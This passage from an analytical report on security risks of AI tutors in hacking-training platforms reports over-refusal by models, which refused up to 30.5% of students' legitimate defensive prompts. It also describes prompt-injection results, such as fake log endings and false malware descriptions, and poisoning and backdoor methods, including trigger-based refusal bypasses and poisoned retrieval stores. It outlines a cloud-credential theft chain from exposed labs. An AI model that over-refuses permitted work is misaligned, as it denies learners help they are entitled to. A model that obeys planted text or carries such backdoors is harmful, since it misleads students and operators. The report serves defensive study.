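The agent is deliberately vulnerable. Retrieved text reaches it unfiltered, and the command tool accepts whatever the agent sends. The exercise therefore shows how the attack works, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. SENSAI cannot run commands, so the same attack could at worst produce bad advice. Skillable's Mentor offers commands, but the learner has to click on them.

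Tools that act without asking are more exposed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that look for weaknesses in servers. A malicious server could hide instructions in its replies and take control of the machine running the agent, and all 14 variants of the attack worked. A practice machine could attack an AI assistant that probes it in the same way.

Assistants for security analysts are the closest match for a tutor that reads terminal output. Analysts use them to read logs, which can contain text written by attackers because servers record the web addresses and usernames that visitors try. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) hid instructions in synthetic attack records and gave the records to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They compared four kinds of instruction, three tasks and four levels of defence, with 120 malicious records for each combination.

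Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got the model to label an attack as harmless. A false claim to be an administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defence. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict corrupted 96% of them. The model usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

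Explaining a screen of output to a student is more like writing a summary than choosing a label, so a tutor may be vulnerable in the same way. The strongest defence in the study, which forced the model's output into a fixed template, reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. A tutor can't use such templates because it has to explain things in its own words. The averages also include instructions that rarely worked, so they make every defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who chose instructions that work. The imitation log ending still succeeded against 38% of summaries under the strongest defence.

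Hidden text can also mislead a model without giving it orders. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false description to samples of Windows malware. It presented the program as a legitimate security product and explained its suspicious features as normal for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified 35 of 50 samples as malicious, but it classified 30 of those as harmless when the false description was added. Direct orders hidden in the same samples changed none of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, though they often rated the malware as less severe or became less certain. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to verify such claims, it still classified 15 of the 35 as harmless.

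A filter that searches for instructions would find none in such a file. In a malware exercise, the tutor might tell a learner that a dangerous sample is safe. Real malware authors have tried cruder methods. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 sample that contained instructions for AI analysts, which the model recognised and refused to follow.

Newer models resist indirect injection better, but none is immune. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for,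 so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not a measure of how often attacks happen.

Someone who writes an exercise would have some of the same advantages. They know what students will be doing when the text appears, and they can open the exercise as a student and try different wordings on the tutor. An attack success rate of one in 200 offers little protection against someone who can make enough attempts.

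Guardrails designed for chatbots may do little to protect AI tutors from prompt injection. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models working as agents and found that filters designed for conversation did poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's environment. More capable models were not automatically safer. Giving the model firmer instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on ordinary work varied from model to model.

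### Why a tutor cannot filter out attack language

Even a request to scan a private program for common flaws could be part of routine testing or the start of a break-in, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

The best evidence on how often models refuse students' legitimate requests comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where US student teams defend working systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 prompts from the event, all of them for legitimate defensive work. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Refusal rates were highest for securing systems (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%), both standard subjects on a security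 course.

The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Rewording the same prompts to remove the claim cut refusals to 13.7%, though riskier requests could explain some of the original gap. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate such claims with jailbreaks, where attackers often pretend to be authorised. A system prompt that describes every user as an authorised student might therefore increase refusals, though the study did not test one.

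Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the prompts. The presence of attack terms and claims of permission predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning predicted them well. The models seem to react to how closely a question resembles a harmful one, as many legitimate questions on a security course do, so removing a few words from a block list would not solve the problem.

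Separate filters have the same problem. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) dropped Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, from its main analysis after the filter rejected 47.2% of a set of harmless prompts. In tests on assistants for security analysts, *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter for statistically unusual text lowered the success rate of attacks from 80.4% to 45.8%, but accuracy on legitimate work fell from 91.5% to 75.0%. The paper does not name the underlying model, so these figures are hard to check.

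A training platform has an advantage over a general chatbot because it has information about the learner's current exercise. SENSAI's system prompt includes the description of the current challenge, so a filter could use it to check whether a question about breaking into a database belongs to the exercise. Checking replies for solutions would be harder. In the EPFL study, software first searched the tutor's reply for the right number and then used a model to check whether the tutor had given it away. But a hacking exercise can have several solutions, and any of them may look like an ordinary explanation until the student runs it.

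## Experiments on corrupted training data and fine-tuned models

An AI tutor can also give bad answers because someone tampered with the material used to build it before a student opened the chat. That material passes through the company that trains the base model, the developer who fine-tunes it, the staff who fill the tutor's document store and the programmers who write the surrounding software. On a training platform, learners' work may also help to build the next model. Researchers have run experiments on several of these stages, mostly with small models and rarely with tutors.

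### 250 documents in the pretraining data

Large models learn mostly from text on the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may supply some of their training data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which for a large model means an impractical number of pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

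They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The trigger was a made-up keyword, and the behaviour was to produce gibberish. They built each poisoned document in three steps:

1. Copy up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document.
2. Add the keyword.
3. Add 400 to 900 tokens (words or parts of words) chosen at random.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the keyword, and measured how random the continuations were. The backdoor failed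 with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is a tiny share of the data, and it shrinks as the model grows:

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Poisoned share | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
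| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Some earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 such documents.

The result does not show that subtler harm is as easy to cause. Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, since any nonsense counts as success and researchers can check for it as soon as pretraining ends. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that researchers can reliably test for vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code. It adds that earlier work found backdoored code harder to achieve than gibberish.

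The made-up keyword probably helped too, because no clean document contains it and so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. Someone who wanted a model to recommend an unsafe way of building database queries would have to outweigh the many pages that recommend the safe way. Using a trigger would avoid this problem, but the bad advice would then appear only in conversations that contained the trigger. On a training platform, the author of an exercise could put the trigger in those conversations.

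Souly and colleagues also tested a more targeted behaviour by training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, and similar-looking triggers usually did not cause the switch. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor. These experiments do not show whether 250 documents would affect a leading model of late 2026, which is far larger and undergoes much more training after the initial stage on web text.

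A platform that rents its model can do little about corrupted training data. SENSAI's operators, like everyone else outside OpenAI, could not inspect the data used to train GPT-4o.

### Fine-tuning on security material

A security company might reasonably fine-tune a model on security material to improve its knowledge of the subject. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) tested what else this changes. The researchers filtered material from sources such as Capture the Flag challenges, academic papers, industry reports and vulnerability databases, and turned it into 54,928 instruction-response pairs on subjects such as malware analysis, simulated phishing and previously unknown vulnerabilities.

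The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on these pairs: Phi 3 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 70B ("7B" means 7 billion parameters). They attacked each model before and after fine-tuning, using tests based on the security non-profit OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Every model became less safe against every type of attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is best.

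Meanwhile, the models got better at answering security questions, and the best fine-tuned model scored 92.5% on the CyberMetric multiple-choice test. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the scoring. Phi 3 Mini scored about 5% before fine-tuning, although guessing among four options should give about 25%. The scoring software probably failed to recognise many of its answers. If so, fine-tuning partly taught the model to reply in the expected format.

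In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, the same researchers (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) repeated the safety tests with a different tool, the attack toolkit garak. They tested four models and again found that all of them became less safe. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of the prompt injection tests before fine-tuning and 68.7% afterwards. The first result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one testing tool, though this was not an independent replication.

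It is less clear that the security content causes the loss of resistance to attacks. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B on school maths problems, on sentences labelled by sentiment and on ordinary code. Attacks succeeded more often after each, and more often still when the data also included harmful examples. A fine-tuned tutor could therefore lose some of its resistance even if its developers removed all malware from the data.

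Fraser and colleagues (2025) suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know they are deploying a model with reduced safety. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure produced surprisingly different safety scores. A single before-and-after comparison, such as the fall from 0.95 to 0.15, is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its exact size.

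### Repairs that bring back refusals

ElZemity and colleagues reworded the instruction and response pairs to include explicit safety precautions, and models fine-tuned on the new version kept much more of their resistance. This repair suits a teaching platform because a good security lesson already contains such precautions, for example a reminder to scan only machines that the learner has permission to test.

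Other repairs work on the model's internals. Asif and Amiri (2026) found in *RefusalGuard* that ordinary fine-tuning gradually shifts and distorts the internal patterns a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Their method keeps those patterns stable while the rest of the model adapts to the new task. Attacks on the resulting models succeeded about as often as on the original model, and the models still did well at the task.

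A developer can try to restore the safety a model lost during fine-tuning. When a model is about to refuse a request, its internal numbers tend to shift in a particular direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to copy this "refusal direction" from the original model into the fine-tuned one by editing some of its parameters. Earlier researchers removed the direction from a model's parameters, which permanently jailbroke it. Anyone who can edit a platform's model files could do the same.

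For a security tutor, though, restoring refusals is only partly an improvement. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested often refused students' legitimate requests, and a repair that restores the original model's caution may bring those refusals back too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents another repair that needs no retraining, measures safety and excessive refusal separately. Its 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts, of which 2,137 test for excessive refusal, including 750 from a set of security tests. An operator who fine-tunes a tutor would need both kinds of measurement, because a model that refuses everything would look safe if only safety were measured.

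Rented models such as those behind SENSAI, Immersive and Skillable keep their provider's safety training unless someone fine-tunes them. The risk is greatest for a platform that downloads an open model and adapts it to its courses.

### Deliberate poisoning of a fine-tuning set

The losses described so far were accidental, but Souly and colleagues also examined an attacker who deliberately plants examples in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger phrase followed by real answers. The model learned to refuse harmful questions unless the trigger was present. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference. They ran some of the same experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning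 service, which any customer could use.

This behaviour is more serious than gibberish, and a routine safety test would miss it because the model behaves properly without the trigger. But the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the public web. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often write such data, but acknowledge that researchers have done less work on how practical this is. Freelance exercise authors on a training platform would be in a similar position if the operator fine-tuned its tutor on their solutions.

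The experiment closest to an AI tutor that quietly misleads students comes from security operations. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to investigate security alerts. The poisoned models seemed to have improved but consistently dismissed genuine alerts about one user. An attacker who controlled that user's account could then act without triggering an investigation.

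Here the trigger is an ordinary username, which analysts would expect to see in an alert. In a tutor, the trigger could be the name of a programming library. The tutor would recommend unsafe settings whenever a student asked about that library and give sound advice on everything else. Karlsen and Eilertsen did not test this, and dismissing an alert is a simpler task than writing plausible but flawed code.

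### Five documents in a retrieval store

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to add a document to the database that an AI tutor searches. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues chose a question and a wrong answer, then wrote a few short texts to produce that answer. Each text has two parts. The first resembles the question closely enough for the search software to pick the text, and in the simplest version it is the question itself. The second, which a language model can write, supports the wrong answer. Adding five such texts per question to a database of millions produced the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

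A large store offers little protection because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question. Unlike indirect injection, the attack usually relies on false information rather than instructions to the model, so a filter for instructions would miss it. The attacker must predict roughly what people will ask, which is easy on a training platform because every student on an exercise faces the same task and many get stuck at the same point.

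The risk depends largely on who can write to the store. Immersive limits its lab assistant and builder tools to its own published catalogue and the customer's custom content. An outsider would have to compromise one of those sources, but a customer's employee who writes custom exercises may already have write access. Skillable's Mentor can consult anonymised support history. If that history includes learners' messages to support staff, some of its text comes from people the company has no particular reason to trust. Anonymising those messages would not remove any false advice in them.

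### The LiteLLM compromise

Learners reach the model and its documents through ordinary software, much of which comes from public package collections. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two backdoored versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use many companies' models through a single interface. The security companies Endor Labs and JFrog were among those that exposed them. Neither version is still on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

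The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in the automated process that builds and releases the package. SANS (2026), a security-training organisation, attributes the wider campaign to a group called TeamPCP and describes how attackers used security scanners to carry out attacks.

According to Endor Labs, the malicious code worked in three stages:

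1. It collected login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and files of secret settings.
2. It tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, by placing a container with elevated rights on every machine in the cluster.
3. It installed a persistent backdoor that checked a remote server for more programs to run.

An AI tutor might well use a package like LiteLLM to connect to its model, and the program that makes the connection has to hold the keys to the model account. If the operator runs the tutor and the practice labs in one Kubernetes cluster, the second stage could let an intruder move from the chat software into the labs and the control layer. The learner would see nothing unusual, since the code stole secrets and did not change the model's answers. However, every question and reply passes through such a package, so a different attacker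 could rewrite the tutor's advice without altering the model.

Downloaded models carry a related risk. Files in some model formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, so an attacker who tampers with one can take over the server.

### A tutor that recommends insecure code

Suppose a student asks how to look up a user in a database, and the tutor recommends pasting whatever a visitor types straight into the query. The program works, but it lets visitors run their own database commands, a flaw known as SQL injection. Such advice is easier to plant in a document store than in fine-tuning or pretraining data, because the attack takes a handful of texts and no training. Poisoned fine-tuning data could make the advice harder to find and remove. Pretraining is the least promising route, since the planted text has to outweigh the honest pages on the subject and its effect has to survive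 the provider's later training.

Students would notice bad advice sooner in some exercises than in others. In an attack exercise, a wrong command usually fails, so the student doesn't get the flag. In a secure programming exercise, vulnerable code can run and pass every functional test. A platform that checks only whether the program works would mark that code as correct, and the student might go on to make the same mistake at work.

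None of the poisoning experiments above involved learners. In the nearest test on people, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave three programming tasks to 30 experienced professional developers, some of whom used an AI assistant that the researchers had poisoned. Those with a poisoned ChatGPT-style assistant were more likely to include insecure code in their programs than those with a poisoned autocomplete tool or no tool.

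Security students may or may not do better. They know less than experienced developers and have more reason to trust a tutor, but their course also trains them to look for flaws. The study covered the code that people wrote during the session, so it does not show whether bad advice changes what someone does months later, which is the greater worry on a course.

### The dispute over TryHackMe and NoScope

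Data can also flow from learners to models, and a training platform's data could be valuable to a company building an AI system that tests for security weaknesses.

One of TryHackMe's founders said so publicly in early September 2025, in a Reddit post advertising for a technical co-founder for such a company. The post survives as *Wanted*, a copy made by the threat-monitoring service OffSeq. The founder promised $1 million in seed money and "an enormous proprietary training dataset", and saw a chance to capture the market with TryHackMe's data.

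The company became NoScope. Its launch announcement says that TryHackMe invested £1 million and that the agent's design draws on TryHackMe's expertise in teaching and hands-on environments. The announcement doesn't mention users' data, but NoScope's website credited TryHackMe's "user journeys". According to Larionova's *TryHackMe's AI Tool Raises Concerns Over User Data Use and Transparency*, the security specialist Tyler Ramsbey drew wide attention to the matter on LinkedIn and YouTube. Critics concluded that TryHackMe had used its customers' work, without asking them, to train a product that might compete with them for jobs.

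On 25 March 2026, TryHackMe denied training any AI model on users' data. It accepted blame for not explaining NoScope clearly and said it had updated the wording. It said it reviews anonymised, combined data to find where learners get stuck, and promised to ask for explicit consent before using anyone's data to improve a specific product.

The reply did not satisfy everyone. *TryHackMe responds to AI data controversy* (2026), from Hacklido, a community site for security enthusiasts, reports that users believed they could opt out of the data terms only by deleting their accounts. It also says TryHackMe asserted that NoScope relies on separate datasets without user data. That would have been a much stronger denial than the one in the company's post, which contains no such statement.

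The problem remained after the wording changed. In late November 2026, NoScope's website still credited the user journeys and stated that all data came with explicit user consent. That seems inconsistent with the March post, which describes asking for consent as something that would happen if the need arose. TryHackMe may have asked some users since then, or NoScope may be counting an earlier agreement as consent. Neither company says in its statement when learners agreed or what they agreed to.

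| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A TryHackMe founder planned to use the company's data for an AI testing business | The founder's recruiting post |
| TryHackMe financed NoScope | NoScope's launch announcement |
| Learners' records help NoScope's agent | NoScope's own advertising |
| Learners gave explicit consent | NoScope's assertion, with no details |
| Learners' records trained a model | Critics' inference from the first three rows, which TryHackMe denies |

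The inference is reasonable but not proven. The "training dataset" in the founder's post might have meant TryHackMe's own exercises, which have known flaws and worked solutions and would be useful without any learner records. The post also described a plan, which the company could have dropped. Even if NoScope uses learner records, it might not train a model on them. Its agent might only look up similar cases, or its staff might study common mistakes when they write the agent's instructions. A learner who objects to helping a commercial product may see little difference between training and these other uses, but the distinction matters if the learner later withdraws consent and wants the data removed.

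### What other platforms promise

TryHackMe's competitors have taken clearer positions. In *We Will Never Use Your Data to Train AI*, Ustun announced that the training platform Hackviser had changed its terms to prohibit training any AI model on learners' commands, solutions or techniques, or selling the data for that purpose. Immersive promises that neither it nor its providers will train the underlying models on customers' data, files, prompts or logs. Both are the companies' own promises, though a contract clause gives customers more to rely on than a blog post.

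PortSwigger, which makes a popular tool for testing websites, openly takes the opposite approach. Its *Academy Lab Telemetry Privacy Notice* states that the company records activity only in certain labs, which it marks before a learner enters. In those labs it collects the learner's actions, the messages to and from the AI and the results of the AI's scans, and one stated purpose is to develop AI features. The company cites its "legitimate interests", not consent, as its legal basis under UK law. Learners who object can skip the marked labs.

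A platform's promise cannot cover what learners publish themselves, and many post their solutions online to show employers what they can do. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack simulation team, argues that public posts, code and conference talks about hacking techniques become potential training data. Fussell expects experts to move their best work into private groups, which would leave beginners with less to learn from.

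Training on learners' records would also give learners a way to attack the model. Anyone can open an account on a public platform, and a person with many accounts could record hundreds of sessions in which, for example, the tester always skips a certain kind of flaw. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that millions of honest sessions might dilute the effect less than an operator would expect. Their experiments used text documents and obvious triggers, so they don't show that this attack would work, but they are a reason to screen the records before training on them.

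## Internet scans of exposed practice labs

Anyone who can reach a practice lab over the internet, including criminals, can do the exercise. The experiments on tutors and training data mostly used systems researchers set up for the test, whereas internet scans examine machines that organisations actually run and can show whether intruders have already accessed them.

*When the Lab Door Stays Open* (2026) reports the main scan of practice labs, by Pentera, a company that sells automated security testing. The work began when a researcher doing a routine check for a client came across Hackazon, a deliberately vulnerable training application, among the client's live systems. A known flaw gave control of the machine, whose cloud role had administrator rights over the client's account.

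To find out how common this was, the researcher took five steps:

1. Choose ten widely used training applications, each with a known flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server.
2. Record features that identify each one, such as its icon, page title and distinctive addresses.
3. Look for those features in Shodan and Censys, which are search engines for internet-connected machines. This gave more than 10,000 raw results.
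4. Contact each result and discard duplicates, dead links and suspected decoys. That left 1,926 live applications on 1,626 servers.
5. Break into the applications hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud with an automated tool, and collect the machines' cloud credentials.

The last step produced 109 sets of credentials, each for a different cloud identity. Collecting them required getting into the labs, which was easy. Of the 616 copies of Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), a popular practice website, 334 still accepted the default username and password.

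An ordinary scan can show that a lab responds to requests, but not what its cloud role can access. Pentera determined what the roles could access by running code on other people's machines. It says it told the affected companies before publication, but doesn't mention asking permission before running the code.

Pentera found files left by intruders in around 20% of the DVWA copies. Some machines were running XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. A companion script restarted the miner if it stopped, restored itself if someone deleted it, and removed rival intruders' files. Pentera also found, in DVWA's upload folder, a web shell, which is a page that lets an intruder manage files and run commands.

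Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks* calls the miner the most common payload, though Pentera's page gives no breakdown. The breakdown matters because miners are stronger evidence of an attack than web shells. One DVWA exercise teaches learners to upload a malicious file, so learners may have left some of the web shells themselves, but coursework doesn't involve mining Monero into a stranger's wallet.

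### Two figures that changed in the retelling

Accounts of the study disagree about what the 20% refers to, and about how much of the sample ran on the three large clouds.

| Account | About 20% of what had signs of intrusion | About 60% of what ran on the three clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Pentera's research page | 616 DVWA copies | 1,626 servers |
| Pentera's press release | All exposed environments | No figure |
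| Help Net Security | DVWA copies | Confirmed applications |
| SiliconANGLE | All exposed applications | Confirmed applications |

The research page is the most reliable source because it gives the underlying counts. Its figures indicate that about 123 copies of DVWA showed signs of intrusion. The press release from Pentera (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Pentera Labs warns vulnerable demo apps are being actively exploited* (2026) would imply about 385 applications, three times as many.

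The cloud figure is 974 of 1,626 servers, or 60%. Pentera doesn't say how many of the 1,926 applications were on those servers. Since every server had at least one, the number of applications is between 974 and 1,274, or 51% to 66%. The press accounts are therefore imprecise here but roughly correct.

Even the DVWA figure has an unclear denominator. Pentera says it did not test the 652 servers outside the three clouds, yet it gives the share as a fifth of all the copies it discovered. If some of those copies were on untested servers, the share among the copies it tested was higher than a fifth.

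E.V.A. Information Security had already published much of the study on 7 August 2025 as *When the Lab Door Stays Open*. Pentera's press release credits the original findings to Noam Yaffe, a senior researcher at Pentera. The two versions have the same title and the same counts of applications, servers and default passwords, so they are one study published twice, and neither independently confirms the other. The counts were at least five months old when Pentera published them.

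E.V.A. reported 94 sets of credentials and gave no percentage for intrusions. It named a fourth affected company, Upwind Security, which Pentera left out. It also described traces of intruders on machines outside the cloud, although it says elsewhere that it did not test self-hosted servers. Pentera doesn't explain the 15 additional sets of credentials, but a second round of testing on the same list could account for them and for the new 20% figure.

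### From a practice website to a cloud account

A practice website usually holds nothing worth stealing. An attacker can still get from it to an organisation's cloud account in four steps:

1. The attacker reaches the website, often with the default password.
2. The website gives the attacker control of its machine, which is what the exercise teaches.
3. The machine asks the cloud for its role's credentials. Clouds offer a "metadata service" that supplies temporary keys to programs on a machine, so that nobody has to store a password there. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that any application on the machine can get them this way. An intruder who controls the application can therefore get them too.
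4. The attacker uses the keys on whatever the role can reach, such as storage, secrets or other machines.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) notes that anyone with stolen cloud credentials can use them from anywhere in the world unless the customer has restricted them. An attacker who copies unrestricted keys from a lab machine therefore no longer needs access to the lab to use them.

Suppose a university runs DVWA on a cloud machine, in the same account as its AI tutor. The lecturer keeps exercise files in a storage bucket (an online folder) and gives the machine a role so that it can fetch them. The outcome of a break-in depends on that role:

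| What the intruder tries | Narrow role: read one bucket | Broad role: administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Read stored files | Gets the exercise files | Gets every bucket, including learners' records |
| Read stored secrets | Fails | Gets database passwords and the key to the tutor's model |
| Start new machines | Fails | Mines cryptocurrency at the university's expense |
| Change permissions | Fails | Creates a new identity that survives the lab's deletion |

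Even with the narrow role, the intruder controls the practice machine and can mine cryptocurrency on it or attack others from it. The key to the tutor's model is also worth stealing because, according to Datadog, criminals resell access to AI services. In Datadog's sample, nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini models do so with long-lived keys, which work until someone cancels them.

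Some roles grant more access than they appear to. Tafani-Dereeper, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, describes a ready-made AWS permission for buying software from Amazon's marketplace. Its holder can start a machine and give it a more powerful role, which leads to full administrator access.

An operator can also receive a broad role without choosing it. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts*, Google creates a default identity and attaches it to each new machine unless the customer chooses otherwise. The identity may automatically receive the "Editor" role, which allows wide changes to a project, depending on the organisation's settings. A separate default setting limits a new machine to reading stored files and a few minor tasks. Google stopped granting the Editor role automatically to organisations created after 3 May 2024, but older organisations may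 still have it.

This probably explains two of Pentera's cases. Practice websites belonging to the internet company Cloudflare and the security company F5 ran on Google machines with the default identity, which gave read access to hundreds of Cloudflare's storage buckets and several of F5's. The Editor role and the default limit together would allow reading but not writing, though Pentera doesn't report the settings. Both companies fixed the problem. Pentera says it did not open Cloudflare's buckets or access sensitive data at F5.

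At the security company Palo Alto Networks, a copy of DVWA led to full administrator access to an AWS account. The company replied that this was an isolated training account with no sensitive data. If so, an intruder would have gained little beyond free computing power. But Pentera also describes a "training" account, whose owner it doesn't name, that contained sensitive secrets and access tokens.

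### Missing labs, decoys and a vendor's interest

Pentera's title refers to "Fortune 500 Cloud Breaches", but the study shows only its own researchers taking over a company's cloud account. In the press release, Yaffe says that attackers obtained cloud credentials and deployed miners. The research page documents the miners, but they don't show that attackers obtained credentials, because a miner can run on a lab machine without them. Pentera also says it can't confirm that intruders had reached the labs of the companies it names. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers take over open labs and that some labs give access to company cloud accounts, but weak evidence that attackers have used that access.

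Pentera says that "many" of the 109 identities had excessive permissions but doesn't say how many, so readers can't tell whether administrator access was typical or rare.

The count of 1,926 probably misses some labs, because it covers only ten applications and leaves out custom exercises and any lab behind a login page or private network. It also depends on what Shodan and Censys had found. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems of internet scanning, drawing on a decade of work with a widely used scanner. It cites research that found only 3% of web services using the basic HTTP protocol on its standard port, so a scan limited to standard ports would miss most of them. Even on the right port, a scan that tries each address once misses about 2.7% of web hosts.

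Some of the labs counted may be honeypots, fake vulnerable machines that security researchers set up to record what attackers do. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) found more than 21,000 honeypots still in their default configuration. Pentera says it filtered honeypots out but doesn't explain how. A convincing fake DVWA would attract miners just as a real one does, so any that Pentera missed could inflate both the number of labs and the share with intruders.

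Nobody knows how many practice labs exist, so the count of 1,926 can't be turned into a rate. The labs' ownership is also uncertain. Pentera describes all 974 cloud servers as "enterprise-owned", whereas E.V.A. had written only that they ran on the three clouds. Both versions state that many results had no obvious owner. From outside, a server on a student's free trial account would look much the same as a company's.

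Pentera benefits commercially if companies worry about forgotten systems, which is more a reason to check its wording than to dismiss its counts. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022), a study with no such commercial interest behind it, supports the same concern. It found that web applications with missing authentication were common and that attackers were already exploiting them at scale. The study did not examine practice labs separately, but an open lab with a default password is a similar target.

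Pentera's results apply to the practice labs of an AI security-training platform. None of the ten applications was an AI tutor, so the results apply to the platform's tutor only if it shares a cloud account with the labs. They may fit improvised labs better than commercial ones. E.V.A. attributes the exposed labs to developers and security engineers who set up a lab for a demonstration, tell nobody and forget it. A company that sells access to labs has more reason to keep track of them.

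Scans of AI services find similar carelessness. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined internet-facing servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Of the 414 servers audited, 380 had at least one authentication weakness. An AI tutor that runs commands in a lab might use such a server, though the study did not cover tutors.

Pentera's data are more than a year old, and AI agents have since made the later steps of an attack easier. Datadog describes agents that combine exposed metadata, overly broad credentials and long-lived secrets to carry out intrusions lasting several days.

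### Isolation measures and what they cost teachers

An operator can't secure the practice machine itself, because learners are supposed to break into it. Rules that forbid learners to leave a lab, such as TryHackMe's, don't help against strangers who never agreed to them. The operator therefore has to keep strangers from reaching the machine or limit what they can do once they have broken in.

| Measure | What it cuts off | Cost to teachers |
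|---|---|---|
| Private network, new passwords | Strangers' access to the lab | Learners must connect and log in before they can start |
| Automatic expiry | Strangers' access to a forgotten lab | Learners can lose unfinished work |
| Narrow role, or none | The machine's access to other resources | Someone must work out what each exercise needs |
| Separate account | The lab's access to the rest of the organisation | More accounts, bills and permissions to manage |
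| Blocked outbound traffic | The machine's access to attackers' servers and new victims | Some exercises and software downloads stop working |
| Frequent rebuilding | An intruder's lasting hold on the machine | Learners start again unless their work is stored elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Nothing by itself, but it can shorten an intrusion | Staff must tell alarms from coursework |

Removing the role is often the easiest measure. DVWA needs only a web server and a database, so its machine usually needs no other cloud access. Where a role is necessary, AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* recommends limiting it to the requests the application makes, and AWS has a tool that drafts such a policy from the role's past activity. On a practice machine, staff should generate that activity in a trial run, because otherwise the policy might permit whatever an intruder had done.

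An operator can also switch off the metadata service, so nothing on the machine can get credentials from it. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that any software relying on the service will then stop working. That software could include the platform's own tools for managing the lab.

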